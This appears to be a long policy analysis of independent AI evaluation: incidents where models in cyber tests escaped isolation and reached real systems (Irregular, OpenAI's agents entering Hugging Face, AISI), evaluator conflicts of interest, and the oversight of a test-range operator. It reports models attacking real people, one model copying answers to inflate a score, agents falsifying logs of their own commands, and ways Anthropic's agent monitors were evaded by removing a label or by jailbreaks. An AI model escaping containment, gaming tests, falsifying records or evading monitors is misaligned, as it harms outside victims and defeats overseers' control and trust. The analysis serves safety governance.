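Anthropic and Irregular describe the limits on the models differently. Anthropic says none of the instructions stated which systems were part of the exercise. Irregular says the instructions for the test with the matching name included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both may be true, because giving a model an address does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Anthropic's new rules require explicit limits, phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about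 the environment.

It is less clear who operated the tests. Anthropic says that its outside partners create some of its evaluations and help run them, and that the models reached the internet "from within or while interacting with" Irregular's environment. It doesn't say who started each run or whose machines the model was working from. OpenAI was plainer about a similar failure of its own, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Irregular "was running" the tests.

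The cause is also unclear. Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration, which are different failures. A better specification would help if each company set up its part correctly but understood the agreement differently. If they agreed on what they wanted and someone set it up wrongly, that would be a misconfiguration, and an acceptance test would help. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). His account suggests a misconfiguration, but it is still unclear who should have noticed it.

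Anthropic says it would have helped to test every path to the internet before the runs began, monitor the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network logs more carefully afterwards. It says that both companies could have done more, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Neither company has said which of them was responsible for any of these checks. If they never decided, each could have done everything it thought was its job and still left the connection open.

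### Irregular's explanation and the outside review

Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company, but missed this one because the website was not widely known. It also says it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and has about 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. The incidents usually occurred late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and were hard to find because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make.

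These difficulties are real, but customers pay such a firm to handle them. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security firm TrustedSec, said that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before offering the service. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular gave no dates or named owners for its corrective measures, and no criteria for outsiders to verify them.

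Irregular maintains that its customers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario. Woodward pointed out that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. A new operator needs to know where the fault lay, because it would repair one scenario if that scenario was at fault, but would have to recheck the whole facility if the network settings were.

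An outside review may settle some of this. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for an eight-week investigation that the two can extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that METR's November 5 report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from this investigation. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by that date.

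### Failures under other operators

Irregular's mistake affected at least three other developers, whose models also reached real systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July and that Google was the last to disclose its case. But Anthropic says it notified Irregular, so in at least that case Irregular seems to have heard from the developer. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* reports that Meta did learn of its case from Irregular, and that the firm has only about 35 employees.

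In a test that OpenAI ran itself, models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the models, and METR and Redwood Research later examined the case. The isolation failed even though there was no outside operator who could have misunderstood the environment.

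AISI deliberately gave models internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it explains that the models used this access in a small number of runs to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI was also more open than Irregular. According to The Record, it published the number of incidents, when it detected them and which models were involved.

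These failures happened under a developer, a commercial firm and a government institute, and they would have needed different remedies. An acceptance test should have found the open connection at Irregular. It might have missed the unknown flaw at OpenAI unless a very capable model helped search for weaknesses. At AISI, the test would have shown the connection working as planned, so only clearer limits or live monitoring could have helped.

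The published counts don't show which kind of operator fails least often, because they can't be turned into comparable rates. Anthropic first reported 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. After a wider search, it reported 7 runs against 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold because Anthropic had added a vast number of transcripts from much less risky work, not because the tests had become safer. The first figure also isn't the failure rate of Irregular's range, because not all of the 141,006 runs were in Irregular's environment. If, for example, only 2,000 of them had an unintended open connection, the rate among those would be 6 in 2,000, or about 1 in 330.

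Other operators count different things. Irregular's "fewer than 1 in 10,000" refers to advanced simulations, but Irregular doesn't give the total. The number of actions at Hugging Face doesn't show how many tests OpenAI ran safely. Operators that search harder also find more, so a low count may only reflect a lack of searching.

### Impartiality and competence

None of these failures required a conflict of interest. AISI sells nothing to the developers it tests, and Irregular had nothing to gain from letting its customers' models attack strangers. Choosing an independent operator helps protect a sponsor from slanted results, but that operator can still leave a network connection open. The sponsor therefore also needs evidence that the operator can run the facility safely.

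An unsafe facility may also produce wrong results. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from a public website, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Such a score would overstate the model's ability even if the operator had no stake in the result.

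Bringing in an independent operator can create a new danger, because each added party must agree with the others on who does what. Two parties have one relationship in which a duty can go unassigned, three have up to three, and four have up to six. A developer that runs its own range can also forget to check a connection, but its staff can't assume that another company has checked it.

There is good evidence that outsiders catch faults that insiders miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's staff knew far more about the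 models than METR did, but METR was in a better position to question their reasoning.

However, METR was reviewing arguments, not checking a network. The Irregular case is closer to an operator's work, and it supports both sides. Two companies were involved for months, and neither noticed the open connection. But Anthropic found the first three incidents only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look, and the fourth only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. Because Irregular worked for several developers, it could also warn Meta about a fault that Anthropic had found.

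A second party helps if it does its own check. Suppose each of two parties would miss an open connection one time in ten. If both check and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss it only one time in a hundred. If each leaves the check to the other, they will miss it every time, and the facility will be less safe than if one of them had run it alone.

### Assigning duties at the invented range

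At the invented range, the security firm keeps the maintenance work and a separate operator runs the tests. The sponsor has also hired an outside engineer, with no client among A, B and C, to settle disputes about failed runs. The handover agreement could assign the safety duties like this:

| Duty | Who acts | Who verifies | How the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Security firm | Operator | Tries to reach the internet from every machine before each series of tests and after every repair |
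| Instructions to the model | Operator | Sponsor | Compares them with the specification, and with one another across A, B and C |
| Live monitoring | Operator | Outside engineer | Stages a harmless breach without warning and times the response |
| Log review | Operator | Outside engineer | Reads a random sample from the sponsor's copy of the logs |
| Notifying victims | Operator | Sponsor | Contacts each victim to confirm that the notice arrived |

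Each cell names only one party. If the firm and the operator shared responsibility for isolation, it would again be unclear who was checking it. The firm sets up the isolation because it maintains the network, but it doesn't verify its own work, since a fault could cost it money. The developers can watch their own models and raise an alarm, but nobody relies on them to do so. They don't write the instructions, because a developer could add a hint that helped its model.

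The operator sends the notices because it will probably know first, and a victim may need to act within hours. But the operator may be tempted to delay if it was at fault, so the agreement could require it to alert the sponsor and the victim at the same time, within 24 hours of finding an intrusion. If the outside engineer works two days a month at $2,000 a day, the checks will cost $48,000 a year, a little over 1% of the range's running costs.

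Suppose the firm replaces a firewall on a Friday and accidentally leaves a connection open. The operator should find it during a check on Monday, before the next series of tests. If the operator skips the check, the live monitor should stop the first run that contacts an outside system. If the monitor also fails, the log review is the last chance to discover the problem.

Reading a sample of the logs would probably not be enough. If six runs had reached the internet and the engineer read a random 5% of all runs, the engineer would have only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The operator should automatically search every log for outside addresses, as Anthropic did in the first stage of its larger search, and use the engineer's sample to check whether the automatic search is missing anything.

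The sponsor also has to decide whether any test may use the internet. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities by default, InfoCom reports. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The sponsor could keep every test offline unless it approves a written exception that gives the reason, the permitted addresses and the name of the person watching the run. The operator could then check for connections that shouldn't be open, and an engineer who found one open would know whether to close it.

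## Appointing and paying the operator

An operator that owns no shares in a developer can still have reasons to please it. The developer may pay for the tests, decide whether to renew the contract, or supply the models the operator needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside testing of AI mostly happens because a developer invites or buys it, so the developer sets the terms.

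They compare this to the credit ratings that banks bought for the securities they were selling before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, so an agency that wanted the bank's future business had a reason to be lenient even if it owned no part of the bank. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

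### Collusion between the tester and the tested

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal hires an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch the agent. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the principal doesn't. If the job is easy, the agent wants the principal to think it is hard, so that the agent can do less work for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is, and can show that proof to the principal or hide it, but can't forge it.

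The agent gains if the supervisor hides the proof, so it will offer the supervisor part of that gain, perhaps as money, a favour or a future job. The principal can pay the supervisor more for the proof than the agent would pay to hide it, or reduce what the agent gains from secrecy, for example by making the agent's pay depend less on measured output. Both responses are costly. Tirole shows that the principal can do no better than a contract that gives the supervisor and agent no reason to collude, but that a supervisor who might collude is worth less to the principal than one who never would.

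At a test range, the sponsor is the principal, the operator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent. If developer A would gain $3 million from hiding a bad result, it could afford to offer the operator a bribe of up to that amount.

The comparison is weaker for forgery. An operator could produce a bad result by misconfiguring the range, and a bonus for every bad result would give it a reason to. Kalkar and colleagues therefore oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures, as well as paying them for favourable findings. A sponsor can instead pay the same fee whatever the result and penalise false reports.

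### What an honest report costs the operator

For an operator that cares only about money, honesty pays if

L < p × F

where L is the income it expects to lose by making an adverse report, p is the chance that the sponsor would detect a false one, and F is the penalty for it.

Suppose the operator of the range in the invented case makes a profit of $0.5 million a year and hopes to renew its contract for five years, which would earn it $2.5 million. If an adverse report on A would raise the operator's chance of losing the renewal from, say, 20% to 60%, an honest adverse report would cost it an expected $1 million (40% of $2.5 million).

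If the sponsor would detect 10% of false reports, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. If it would detect 50%, a penalty above $2 million is enough. A small firm might go bankrupt before it paid $10 million, which equals 20 years of its profit from the range. If the firm could pay at most $2.5 million, the sponsor would have to detect more than 40% of false reports.

Giving A no say in the renewal is much cheaper. An adverse report then doesn't affect the operator's chance of keeping the contract, so L falls to zero and even a small risk of a penalty favours honesty.

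A could still reward the operator in other ways. A consulting contract with a profit of $300,000 would raise L to that amount, and at 10% detection the penalty would again have to exceed $3 million. A could also stop submitting models, which would reduce the income of an operator that charged by the test. The sponsor can address both problems by barring the operator from other work for the developers and paying it a fixed annual fee, even in a year when A submits nothing.

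### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on such changes comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the trial changed several things together:

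- A random draw decided which auditor visited which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the researchers measured the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

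Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The more truthful reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A sponsor that copies only the central payment shouldn't expect the full effect.

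### Applying the trial where operators are scarce

Central payment and fixed fees would be easy to use at an AI test range. Random assignment is harder because it needs more auditors than the small field of AI evaluation can supply. If only three operators were competent to run the range, A could try to stay on good terms with all three.

The sponsor can still keep the developers out of the choice and use random assignment for smaller decisions. For example, it could keep a list of six outside engineers and draw two each month to judge the discarded runs, so that A would not know whom to influence.

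The sponsor can also have a second team repeat some tests, but a single repeat may reveal little. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% and the operator reports 30 successes in 100 attempts. If the second team made another 100 attempts, it would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the team repeated a fifth of all tests, the overall chance of detection would be about 5%, so if honest reporting cost the operator $1 million, the penalty for misreporting would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that cost. The sponsor would do better to check the logs as well, since they could show directly that the operator had discarded successful runs.

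The scarcity of operators also weakens the penalty, because an operator won't take a threat of dismissal seriously if dismissing it would close the range. The sponsor could solve both problems by having a second organisation do the repeat tests and so learn to run the range. If repeating a fifth of the tests added a fifth to the running costs, this would come to $800,000 a year. That is expensive for a check alone, but it would also give the sponsor a trained replacement.

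*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends rotating assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. An operator in its last term has no renewal to lose. But it may look to the developers for its next job, and each new operator needs time to learn the facility. In the earlier start-up example, a newcomer's inexperience cost the sponsor $2 million over two years. Changing operators every five years would therefore cost an average of $400,000 a year.

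### Sources of money

A funder may be able to punish an operator by withdrawing money. The main funding sources differ in who holds that power and what a sponsor can do about it.

| Source | Who could punish an adverse report | How a sponsor can limit this | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer under test | That developer | Control the appointment and renewal itself | The developer may still threaten not to pay |
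| Voluntary pool | Any large contributor | Collect several years' money in advance | Contributors may not pay again |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by lobbying for lower fees | Have fees set by law or an independent body | Needs legislation and an organisation to run it |
| Public money | Politicians | Secure funding for several years | Pay limits and budget cuts |
| Donations | Donors | Find many unrelated donors | Unpredictable, and donors may own shares in developers |
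| Insurers | The insurer, or a developer that changes insurers | Use test rules that neither controls | Insurers may disregard losses they don't cover |

Some supporters of private oversight would let developers choose their own verifier. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. This could keep standards up to date, since private verifiers may understand the technology better than a government agency.

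Competition among verifiers helps if the customer wants an accurate result. But a developer may prefer a certificate that is easy to get, and then verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would have to outweigh a strict verifier's risk of losing business.

A pooled fund that chose and paid the assessors would let developers fund testing without choosing the tester. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. At that rate, developers A, B and C could cover the invented range's running costs of $4 million a year if their combined capital spending on general-purpose AI were $8 billion a year.

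Developers could still threaten to stop paying into a voluntary fund. If the three developers paid equal shares and C left after a bad report, the range would lose a third of its income. To prevent this, the sponsor could require each of them to pay $4 million into a trust at the start, enough for three years. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, to last six years, and the trust rather than Meta holds the board members' contracts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still needs Meta to add more.

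Kalkar and colleagues would make the levy compulsory and exclude both developers and evaluators from governing the fund. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting test plans. A committee would check their expertise and security first, then compare prices only among adequate bids. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't choose one itself. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, such as collecting the data and delivering the report. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

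The precedents for this plan support only parts of it. US law requires public companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but the companies still pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their products, but the reviewers work for a government agency. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, since it can appoint an outside reviewer and make the financial firm under review pay. It can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, which a sponsor worried about leniency would want to avoid.

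Many of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet, and a badly chosen committee could favour one developer or one school of thought. Kalkar and Chowdhury also work for organisations in the evaluation field, which might benefit from compulsory funding. This is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it doesn't weaken the argument about who pays.

Public funding removes the need for developers' money but exposes the operator to the budget cuts and pay limits that have affected government testers. A sponsor can also combine public and industry money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, independently of the funders and of each other.

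### Donations and the case of METR

METR relies on donations to avoid depending on the developers it evaluates. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that this group of donors raised about $38 million for a project shared by METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, which would be enough to run the invented range for a little over four years.

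METR refuses donations from AI companies' employees, a policy that seems to have replaced a looser one. In an undated post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR accepts free model access from developers but no fees, so it could investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face without having OpenAI as a paying client. Epoch AI, by contrast, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also accepts some from large AI companies, including Google (*Support us*).

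METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, arguing in part that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR access for further work, including the investigation of its models' escapes. But the public may never hear about evaluators that softened their reports or that developers quietly stopped inviting, so one example can't show how common such pressure is.

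Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust a tester of oil companies if its donors and staff had similar ties to the oil industry.

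Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust the evaluator. This is a fair standard for an organisation that wants governments to rely on its findings. But his map of connections doesn't show that any reports were biased, and a donor's influence depends on how much funding the evaluator would lose if that donor left. If ten unrelated donors each gave a tenth of the budget, one unhappy donor could remove only 10%. The risk is larger if the same few donors support most of the field, since an evaluator that offended one of them might be unable to find other funding.

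### Letting insurers pay

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposed laws under which developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. It argues for compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would risk its own capital on its assessment of a developer. If it underestimated the risk, it would charge too little and later have to pay the claims, while if it overestimated the risk, the developer could find a cheaper insurer.

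Both mistakes cost the insurer money, so it has a better reason to want an accurate test than a verifier that earns the same fee whatever happens. But this works only if courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI risks may be global and affect many people at once, which makes them much harder to insure than car accidents.

A limit on the policy's payout would weaken the incentive further. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would cause $50 billion of damage, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, of which the insurer bears only $1 million. A test that led the developer to halve the risk would be worth $25 million a year in total but only $500,000 to the insurer. The insurer might therefore refuse to pay for a test that was well worth doing.

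Insurance would also be a poor way to fund the invented range, whose purpose is to compare three models. If the operator unfairly ranked B below A, the ranking would hurt B, but there might be no claim against A's insurer. An insurer could still buy the range's results to help set premiums, as long as it had no control over the scoring.

### Rules on ownership and payment

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common terms for independent testing with its AEF-1 standard, which covers independence, access and transparency. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to the standard, so some evaluators helped write the rules they now use. They had useful experience, but they also had a reason to avoid rules that would exclude them.

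More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders called for further protections in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 18, 2026. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, but a sponsor could apply much of it to an operator.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer under test did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this would let one developer control the organisation that tests its competitor. The section's wording supports his reading, since it mentions only the developer under test. Another section would require the evaluator to disclose shares in it that a competitor owned, but would not forbid a competitor from owning them.

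Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during April 2025 and OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the firm. The Forum's letter goes further than AEF-1, because its signatories want no frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator. It is less clear whether that would exclude an evaluator in which such a company holds a small minority stake. A sponsor should therefore set a limit, such as 5%, and apply it to every developer whose models the operator tests.

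Under the letter's conditions, the operator can receive no reward that depends on the findings and can have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture on the day the letter appeared. That choice seems to fail the second condition because Accenture was also promoting Anthropic's tools.

The letter's signatories ask for funding arrangements that would assure evaluators of continued money after an unflattering report, though they don't forbid a developer to pay an ordinary fee. Assured funding is the right aim because it gives evaluators less to lose by reporting honestly. The signatories don't specify an arrangement, but a contract paid several years in advance or a compulsory levy could provide that assurance.

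Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator, and that donors to evaluators may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A contract can reduce the first problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access before a review begins, and Adan and colleagues recommend written terms that last several years and cover renewal. The contract would also have to cover models the developer hasn't yet built, or the developer could keep its promise on old models and withhold the new one.

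### Rules on past and future jobs

People involved in the Forum's work responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, but he found its rules on employment too narrow. Under the standard, evaluators state whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Many scientific journals ask about earlier ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, considers competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

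Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still no. METR made the talks public in the assessment's list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which is broad enough to cover job talks. The specific question doesn't cover them, and this matters most when an evaluator only fills in the checklist.

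Family ties raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before testing its model, and says that no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. Kalkar and colleagues support a stricter rule from other researchers that excludes a person from an evaluation if they or an immediate relative directly own shares in the company. A sponsor that adopts this rule should state whether siblings count as immediate relatives.

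The Forum's letter has no clause on evaluators' past or future jobs. Its ban on rewards that depend on the findings might cover a job that a developer offered in return for a good report. But a developer would rarely state such a condition, and an evaluator might want to please the developer even without an offer.

A future job can matter more to an engineer than the operator's contract. Suppose an engineer at the range earns $200,000 a year and could earn $400,000 at A. Over five years, the job at A would pay $1 million more. If an adverse report lowered the engineer's chance of getting that job by 20 percentage points, reporting honestly would cost the engineer $200,000 on average. If dishonesty had a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty needed to deter it would exceed $2 million, which the engineer probably couldn't pay.

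The sponsor would therefore need to limit what the engineer can decide. Bak-Coleman cites a rule of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology for panels that write medical guidelines. A member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. At the range, an engineer who was discussing a job with A could still explain the logs, but someone else would decide which runs by A, B and C to discard.

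The sponsor could also require the engineers who judge discarded runs to wait a year before joining any of the three developers. Some good candidates would refuse, and the sponsor might have to pay the others to accept the restriction. If only two of the ten engineers made these judgements, paying each half a year's salary during the wait would cost $200,000 in total. The other eight could join A without waiting.

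## Overseeing the operator

Rules on pay and employment give an operator fewer reasons to misreport, but someone still has to check its reports for deliberate misstatements and honest mistakes.

A sponsor with good engineers could check the operator's work itself, but it may not welcome bad news about its own facility. If the sponsor had already published a ranking of developers A, B and C, it would be embarrassed to learn that the operator had discarded the wrong runs. An overseer that can report without the sponsor's approval has less reason to ignore such a mistake.

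The most relevant recent experience comes from embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company. Like the facility's operator, the company runs the systems and keeps the records, and the evaluators do much of an overseer's job.

### Two early embedded assessments

In March 2026, METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. These agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The monitors are also AI models, which read what the agents do and flag anything that looks harmful.

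According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluator found that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label, so the agent's work could escape monitoring. A bug also hid the work of subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. Simple jailbreaks (inputs designed to trick a model) reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors had been warned about the attack.

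METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send the model questions would probably have missed it. But one person could examine only part of the system in three weeks. Even monitors that catch every problem are of little use if nobody reads their warnings, and METR doesn't report checking whether staff acted on them.

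METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the second assessment at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They used AI tools to help review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000. The outside engineer at the invented range costs $48,000 a year, so one such investigation would use up more than eight years of the engineer's budget.

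The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because machines had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of their own commands. Even a very small gap in monitoring can include the most dangerous tests. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cyber evaluations in which the attack began.

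This assessment also had serious limits. The investigators began after the damage had occurred, could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and relied on AI tools that were often unreliable.

### The powers an overseer needs

An overseer needs access to live systems and raw records. With only the operator's summary, it could confirm that 30 successes in 65 runs is 46%, but it would not know that the operator had discarded another 35 runs. The OpenAI case shows that even raw logs may be incomplete or false, so the machines should send a copy of the logs directly to storage that the operator and the tested models can't alter. The overseer also needs to interview the engineers, who may know about faults that were never logged.

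The operator can fairly refuse to let the overseer take records away or read material unrelated to the tests. It also has reason to worry about the overseer's security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The operator can reduce this risk without withholding the records by doing what banks do for European Central Bank inspectors, who get a lockable room and read-only access to the bank's systems.

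Unannounced visits matter because an operator that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Suppose the operator of the invented range skips the isolation check before one series of tests in five. An overseer that announces its visits may find every isolation check done. If it arrives without warning before 4 randomly chosen series a year, it has a 59% chance of catching at least one skipped check, and with 12 visits the chance rises to 93%.

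The operator can require visitors to have an escort, or keep them out of a room where entry would spoil a run. These precautions should delay a check by no more than an hour or so. A surprise test of the alarms can also disrupt real work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests labelling the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the alerts it causes. At the range, only one senior person should be able to see the label, or the staff who answer alarms would know the emergency was a drill.

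If the overseer has no right to publish, the sponsor can withhold its report of a serious fault. B and C might then never learn that the operator had treated A's failed runs more generously than theirs. The operator can reasonably ask the overseer to leave out passwords, unrepaired weaknesses and details of unreleased models.

The hardest cases are those in which the evidence is itself a trade secret. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is plausible because the assessment was about how AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on missing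 material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could see where the gaps were but still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. At the range, the sponsor could reduce this problem by always receiving the full report, even if each developer received a version without the other developers' secrets.

The overseer also needs someone to turn to if the operator ignores a finding. If its only contact is the manager who approved a faulty setup, that manager can delay replying until the overseer gives up. A right of escalation lets the overseer take the matter to the operator's board, then to the sponsor or a government body. The operator can fairly ask for a chance to correct factual errors and a fixed time, such as ten working days, to repair the fault before the overseer escalates. It can't fairly ask for that delay if a model may be attacking someone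 outside the range.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the work. An overseer without that power who found an open connection during a test could only report it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

Stopping the invented range costs the sponsor about $11,000 a day and delays the tests. That is a small loss compared with an attack on a stranger's network, but the losses add up if the overseer stops the range over every disagreement. The operator can fairly refuse a stop requested only because the overseer prefers another scoring method. The contract could let the overseer stop the range only for listed safety faults, such as an open connection or a dead alarm, and for no more than 48 hours unless the sponsor extends it.

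The sponsor should keep the power to replace the operator and use the overseer's findings as evidence. If the overseer chose the next operator, it would have a reason to report that its choice was working well.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions for evaluators and developers to settle before an assessment begins. Its recommendations are about how companies use AI internally, but a sponsor can adapt them to a test facility. The right-hand column applies them to the invented range.

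| Question | Recommendation for AI developers | At the invented range |
|---|---|---|
| What can the evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and model alignment (whether models pursue their developers' intended goals) | Isolation, test settings, discarded runs and alarms |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work | The sponsor's copy of the logs, the live monitor and private interviews |
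| How long does the assessment last? | Continuously | Part-time, for the whole operating contract |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | On random days, and after every incident or major repair |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance | The same, as part of the operating contract |
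| What do the evaluators publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | A quarterly report, with the full version for the sponsor |
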